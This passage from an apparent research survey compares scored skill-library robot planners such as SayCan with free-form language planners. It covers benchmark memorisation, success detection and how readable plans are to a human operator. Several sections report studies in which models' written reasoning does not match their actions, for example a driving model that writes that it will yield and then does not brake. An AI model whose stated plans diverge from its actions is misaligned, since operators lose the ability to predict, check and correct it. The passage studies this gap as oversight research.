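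*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% on the standard tasks come largely from memorised training examples, because the benchmark tests almost exactly the situations seen in training. According to the survey, OpenVLA and π0 fell from over 90% to 0% when the objects had moved slightly, while π0.5 still scored 38% on one group of tasks. An instruction can therefore be in the controller's effective skill set when the mug is in its usual place, but not after someone moves it.

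Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, tested how well a controller can perform using memory alone. Their program looks up recorded situations similar to the current one and repeats the movements that followed, without training a policy. It reached 91.7% on LIBERO, and its performance fell less under the LIBERO-Plus changes than that of any other controller in the comparison. They also examined nine public vision-language-action models and found that the models' movements stayed close to the demonstrations.

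This makes the controller's behaviour closely resemble step matching. Given an unfamiliar sentence, it may produce the movements that usually followed in a similar scene. If the recordings always show a dirty mug going into the sink and the planner writes "turn the mug upside down", the robot might put the mug in the sink, much as step matching might replace "turn off the stove" with "switch on stove". Unlike this kind of controller, step matching also provides the name of the action it chose and a similarity score that a program can check.

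LIBERO is an extreme case, with only 40 tasks in these four groups. Training data from a hundred homes includes many kitchens where several instructions are possible, so a controller trained on it is more likely to learn to use the text. The five-object test for π0.5 is better evidence about such controllers, because any of the objects could have been the right one.

A planner can also keep unusual wording from reaching the controller. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system in which the planner handles rephrased requests and the controller never receives them. If the planner always writes "pick up the mug", the controller gets the same instruction whether the user said "grab", "fetch" or "get me". This works well for ordinary requests, but it narrows the range of steps. The more strictly a planner keeps to wording the controller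 knows, the more its output resembles a choice from a fixed list.

### What replaces the affordance score

Where SayCan scores each skill's chance of success, a free-form planner simply writes a step. The chance that the step works is

$$\sum_{\ell} p(\ell \mid o, i)\; P(\text{success} \mid o, \ell).$$

The system never computes the second factor. It works well only if the planner has learned to write steps that are likely to succeed.

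Camera images give the planner part of this information, such as whether there is a sponge on the counter. But a planner may not make good use of the image. Hu and colleagues got better results when the planner first marked the objects with boxes and described the scene in words, even though this added nothing not already in the image. They suggest that vision-language models tend to neglect images as tasks become harder.

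Training also supplies part of the missing estimate of whether a step is possible. The final stage of π0.5's training used robot movements only from successful recordings. A planner trained on labelled recordings learns which steps people chose in similar scenes, and those steps were usually possible. The sessions in which users directed the trained controller come even closer to an affordance score, because they involve the policy that will move the arm. SayCan's values for picking came from a different policy than the one that moved its arm.

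The planner learns this way to favor feasible steps without scoring each one. Successful recordings contain few examples of what to avoid, such as a drawer that is too stiff for the gripper. Black and colleagues report trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that are hard to open. They also describe the planner getting distracted and opening and closing a drawer several times while putting things away.

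**Success detection.** As in Inner Monologue, a detector can report to the planner whether a step has worked. Hu and colleagues compared three rules for ending a step: a fixed timer, a success detector, and a duration that the planner predicted in advance. The detector did consistently well and tolerated moderate errors, while the predicted durations did worst. However, their detector used the simulator's internal data, which a real robot lacks. Delay also matters on real robots, and *Gemini Robotics 1.5* notes that models often take so long to judge success that the answer is already out of date.

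Detecting failures can't replace an affordance score when a failed attempt does damage. If the robot knocks a glass off the shelf while reaching for an object behind it, detecting the failed grasp comes too late. An affordance score computed before the attempt could have led the planner to move the glass first.

Ai and colleagues add other information to the written step. A second model generates an image of what the scene should look like shortly afterwards, which can show details missing from the text, such as how to grip the handle when the step is "open the fridge door". Their training recordings are also labelled for speed, quality (from 1 to 5) and mistakes, so engineers can ask the controller for fast, high-quality movements without mistakes. This can improve how the robot carries out a step, but it doesn't give engineers an estimate of how likely a mistake is.

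Such a system can still include a learned value, as in the hierarchical model trained on both successful and failed demonstrations. In Hi Robot, the planner and controller get information about each other's abilities only from their training examples. Shi and colleagues suggest telling the planner how well the controller completes each command. An engineer could start by recording the text of every step with the success detector's result. After enough runs, this would give a success rate for each common wording, but not for a sentence the planner writes for the first time.

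## What a human operator can read from each kind of plan

Both kinds of planner write their steps in ordinary language, so a person supervising the robot can read what it is about to do. How much this helps depends on four questions:

- Does the operator understand the words?
- Do the words predict how the robot will move?
- Can someone review every possible step in advance?
- Does the text reflect what determined the robot's behaviour?

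Roboticists studied part of this problem well before language models could plan. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separates two inferences that a person makes while watching a robot arm. A movement is legible if someone who sees only its beginning can tell the goal. It is predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* calls these inferences action-to-goal and goal-to-action. For a goal $g$ and a movement $\xi$, $P(g \mid \text{start of } \xi)$ is high if the movement is legible, and $P(\xi \mid g)$ is high if it is predictable.

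Dragan and colleagues found that moving as people expect can conflict with revealing the goal early. Suppose two cups stand side by side. People expect a straight reach, but it doesn't show which cup the robot is reaching for until the hand is almost there. Swinging the arm wide to the left shows early that the goal is the left cup, but looks odd.

A written step such as "pick up the left cup" gives the operator the goal before the arm moves. The operator still has to predict the movement from the words and work out the purpose of the step. For example, a robot that fetches a sponge might be about to wipe the table or hand the sponge to someone. The 2013 definitions cover what an observer infers, but not whether the words influenced the robot.

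### A scored plan for "tidy the table"

Suppose an operator asks SayCan's robot to tidy the table. The robot is standing at the table, which has a Coke can and an apple on it, and the sponge is on a counter. The operator's screen could show these invented scores:

| Skill label | Language score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the coke can" | 0.30 | 0.80 | **0.240** |
| "find a sponge" | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
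| "pick up the apple" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| "done" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

Ahn and colleagues show similar charts for real requests and count this openness among SayCan's advantages. Of the Generative baseline, which writes steps and matches them to skills, they write that it "loses the explicit option probabilities, and thus is less interpretable". The argument rests on three premises:

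1. Every step is a label from a fixed list.
2. Each label names a skill that engineers have tested.
3. The scores show which other skills the program considered, and why it passed them over.

If all three hold, the operator should be able to understand every choice the robot makes.

A fixed list helps with safety because an engineer can read the fifty or so labels from the main tests in a few minutes and delete any that seem dangerous. Reviewing the possible plans is much harder, since fifty labels allow 50<sup>5</sup>, or 312.5 million, sequences of five steps. Most of these are nonsense, but some combine harmless steps into a bad plan. For example, picking up an apple, driving to the trash can and putting down the apple are all acceptable steps, but together they can throw away food that someone wanted.

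The premise about tested skills is weaker because a test measures how often a skill works, while the operator wants to know what the arm will do. The label "Pick up the coke can" doesn't specify which can, or the grip, path or speed. A neural network determines all of these, with no explanation for the operator. Some labels are misleading. For "Find a sponge", the robot drives to stored coordinates instead of searching. And because SayCan assumes every skill succeeded, the operator's screen could list a failed step as done.

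The scores are the most useful part of the display. They are the actual basis for the choice of skill, and because they appear in separate columns, the operator can distinguish a skill that seems irrelevant from one that seems impossible. In the table, "pick up the sponge" has a product close to zero mainly because the sponge is out of reach. If its language score were near zero instead, an engineer would have to fix the prompt or the language model.

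However, the scores don't show why the model favored a particular skill. One user told SayCan's robot about a workout and asked for a drink and a snack to recover. The robot brought water and an apple, and Ahn and colleagues explain that it had to understand the request as one for something healthy. That may be right, but no label or score contains the word "healthy". The robot could also have chosen the apple because apples were common in the prompt's examples. The variant of SayCan that writes an explanation before scoring would state a reason, but someone would still have to check whether that reason affected the choice.

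An operator also can't treat the scores as ordinary probabilities. In the table, the can scores 0.240 and the sponge 0.225, so the decision was close. But nobody has compared the scores with the results of real attempts, so an operator can't tell how often the higher-scoring option is right when the lead is this narrow.

Generating steps doesn't have to mean losing the probabilities, since KnowNo reads one for each step that its language model writes.

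In the tidying example, the screen shows that the robot will pick up the can, but not whether it will take the can to the trash or to a counter. The program makes that choice only after the robot has picked up the can. If the can is half full and belongs to a colleague, the operator has to be watching at that moment to stop the robot from throwing it away. Engineers could add a preview by letting the language model continue the plan as if every skill had succeeded. But the later affordance scores depend on states the robot hasn't reached, so the real plan might differ.

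### The same request in free-form text

A planner that writes freely could show the operator this plan before the robot moves:

1. Throw the empty Coke can in the trash.
2. Put the apple in the fruit bowl.
3. Wipe the table with the sponge, because there is a sticky patch near the edge.

The operator now knows where the robot will take the can and has time to object. The plan also includes a reason for the wiping, whereas SayCan's labels can't include one.

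Each of these details might be wrong or have no effect. The can may not be "empty" if the planner misinterpreted the camera image. The controller may be unable to wipe, and the plan has no score to show the operator that the third step is doubtful. Even if the controller can wipe, "near the edge" may not change what it does. Nobody could have reviewed these three sentences in advance, because the planner generated them for this table.

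Whether a system shows the operator a whole plan is a separate design choice from whether it generates free-form steps or selects from a fixed skill library. Hi Robot generates one short command about every second, so its operator sees no further ahead than SayCan's. Text2Motion uses a fixed set of skills and finds a complete sequence before the robot moves. If a planner can revise its steps along the way, the robot may not follow the plan the operator first saw.

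Free-form plans can also look more complete than they are. In their VirtualHome tests, Huang and colleagues noticed that smaller models such as GPT-2 often left out obvious actions or just reworded the task. For "Go to sleep", the entire plan was "Go to bed". Plans from the largest GPT-2 averaged 4.24 steps, compared with 9.66 for plans written by people. Annotators sometimes marked such short plans correct, so the ratings overstate the plans' quality. Huang and colleagues suggest that the annotators were overlooking the same obvious actions.

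The mistake comes partly from the reader, who knows how to go to bed and fills in the missing steps without noticing. GPT-2 is very old, and the annotators rejected most of its plans, but an operator who approves a robot's plan at a glance could make the same mistake with a much better model. A fixed skill list prevents this particular error, because "go to bed" can appear in a plan only if the robot has a skill with that label.

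### What people can predict from a robot's words

No user study seems to have compared what operators can predict from a scored plan with what they can predict from a free-form plan for the same robot. The closest evidence comes from studies of short announcements and of explanations that a language model writes after the fact.

In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short online videos of the four-legged robot Spot moving around pedestrians. After each video, participants chose one of six answers to predict what the robot would do next. When the robot gave no signal, they were right about 14% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. Body movements such as leaning into a turn raised accuracy to 44%, lights to 58%, spoken phrases to 82% and written phrases to 88%.

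The phrases, such as "TURNING LEFT", came from a small fixed set, so they resembled SayCan's labels more than free-form text. They also matched the answers almost word for word. The study therefore mainly shows that people believe the labels they read, but doesn't show how well they would predict a robot's movements from a phrase like "tidy the table". Cohen and colleagues add that online videos may exaggerate the benefit of explicit signals.

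People weren't always more confident when they were more accurate. Body movements tripled the share of correct answers, yet average confidence fell from about 4.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Trust did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the signals.

Some videos contained contradictory signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the body turned left. Viewers were less confident with these than with consistent signals, but no less confident than with no signal, and their trust fell only slightly. An operator may therefore not become very suspicious when a robot's words and movements disagree.

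Longer explanations bring other problems. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, had 29 people watch a simulated agent in a search-and-rescue game on a grid. They predicted its next move, read an explanation of its behaviour and predicted again. The researchers compared four kinds of explanation:

- prose that a language model wrote from a decision tree, a set of if-then rules trained to imitate the agent
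- the same rules in fixed template sentences
- prose that a language model wrote from examples of the agent's past moves
- explanations by a human expert

The prose based on rules worked about as well as the expert's explanations. It made the odds of a correct prediction four times as high as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with the prose based on past moves, and 18 times as high as with the template sentences. The templates reproduced the rules directly, but people predicted much better from readable prose about the same rules. SayCan's display of scores might likewise be accurate and still not help an operator very much.

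Readable prose can mislead operators, because participants couldn't tell which explanations contained invented facts. They also showed no significant preference between the two kinds of language-model prose, although one led to far better predictions. In interviews, some said an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it just as much or more. Asking operators whether a robot's explanations are helpful is therefore a poor way to test the explanations. The study used university students and grid-world agents that never acted on the explanations, so the effects may differ in size for robot plans.

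### Whether the text affected the behaviour

An operator can understand a plan perfectly and still be wrong about the robot's behavior if the text had little effect on its movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot selected its action. Reasoning can improve performance without showing an operator how the robot chose its action.

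With SayCan, the controller receives the selected label, so the label on the screen is the command the robot is trying to carry out. The question is harder for vision-language-action models that write their reasoning before they move. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes how such models learn. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors, one for the text and one for the movements:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{reason}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reason}} + \lambda_{\text{act}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}.$$

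The model is trained to produce text that resembles the training text and movements that resemble the recorded ones, but neither part of the training objective directly checks that the text and movements agree. *Do What You Say* uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome.

The most direct test is to change only the text and see whether the robot behaves differently. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this in simulation with DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a few sentences about the scene and its next motion before every ten movements. They replaced the names of objects in that text, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". The ten tasks were from LIBERO's Goal group, in which only language identifies the task.

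| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | What the model writes for the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | What the model writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Each row covers 600 runs. With a corrupted instruction, correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points and helped on all ten tasks, so the written reasoning does affect the robot's movements. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal runs, but success stayed 38 points below them.

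In the test most relevant to an operator, the instruction was correct but the reasoning was swapped, so the text named the wrong objects throughout. The robot still completed the original task in about three-quarters of the runs, so an operator relying on that text would have expected the wrong action in most of them.

One reason may be that DeepThinkVLA's movements depend on the instruction as well as the reasoning. In π0.5, the user's request does not directly influence the movements, so the written step should be a better guide to them. Models also differ in which text they follow. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another model, GraspVLA, in which the reasoning and the instruction described different tasks. GraspVLA completed the task in the reasoning in 94.20% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction.

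The effect of changing the reasoning also depends on how much of the task the scene reveals. In an earlier run, swapping the objects in the reasoning lowered the score by 19.3 points in LIBERO's Goal group but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other three groups, where the scene reveals more.

Training can also leave a model with reasoning that doesn't help it. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reports a test in which researchers changed the physical effects of the robot's actions. A version that had learned its reasoning only by imitation lost 32.0 points, about as much as the 31.6 lost by a version without reasoning. The full model therefore also learns from rewards for completing the task. This result concerns whether the reasoning helps, so it doesn't show that the text had no effect on the robot's movements.

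Self-driving models can describe one action and plan another. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add a cyclist to a road scene. One model wrote that it should slow down, then planned to speed up. Another, Alpamayo-1.5, wrote that it would yield but steered without braking.

The researchers also measured how often a model's planned path matched its written justification, using about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany. The match rate was 43.2% for a model trained by imitation and 59.1% after further training for accurate paths. It reached 71.1% when the training also rewarded consistency between the image, the text and the path, though the paths were slightly less accurate. The researchers used Google's Gemini to judge the matches. In a check on 100 cases, its judgments agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the kind of match.

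Foutter and colleagues point out that even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that the text caused the action. A model could choose its path in some other way and write a justification that happens to fit. Their strict definition of faithfulness requires an intervention like the one Trinh and colleagues carried out. If someone replaces the written decision "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car's path has to turn right.

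Foutter and colleagues tested whether more consistent reasoning would also help with rare hazards, using 66 edited scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded in line with its reasoning in only 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference of about two scenes.

### Correcting a robot in words

An operator who spots a bad step also needs a way to change it. *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025) tested a system in which a language model rewrites the robot's plan when a user asks for a change. In a cleaning task, every participant got a logical plan that the robot could carry out, after an average of 2.4 rounds. One participant was only partly satisfied with a revision that followed the request but still lacked two elements needed for the cleaning, which the request hadn't mentioned. People can leave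 out obvious steps when correcting a plan, just as Huang and colleagues' annotators overlooked them when judging one.

A person can also edit the reasoning of the model that moves the arm. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment by Zawalski and colleagues, who rewrote a robot's reasoning once per attempt using human feedback. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. However, a mistaken correction may send the robot to the wrong object.

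Suppose the operator of the tidying robot notices that the Coke can isn't empty and tells the robot to put it on the counter. A free-form planner can rewrite the first step immediately, and the operator can check the new wording before the arm moves. With SayCan, the program could add the remark to the language model's prompt. This should raise the score for driving to the counter, but the operator can't confirm this until the robot has picked up the can and the next scores appear.

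If the operator also asks the robot to keep the can upright, SayCan's plan can't include that request because no skill label covers it. A free-form planner can copy the request into its next step, but the operator has to watch the can to see whether the controller follows it.
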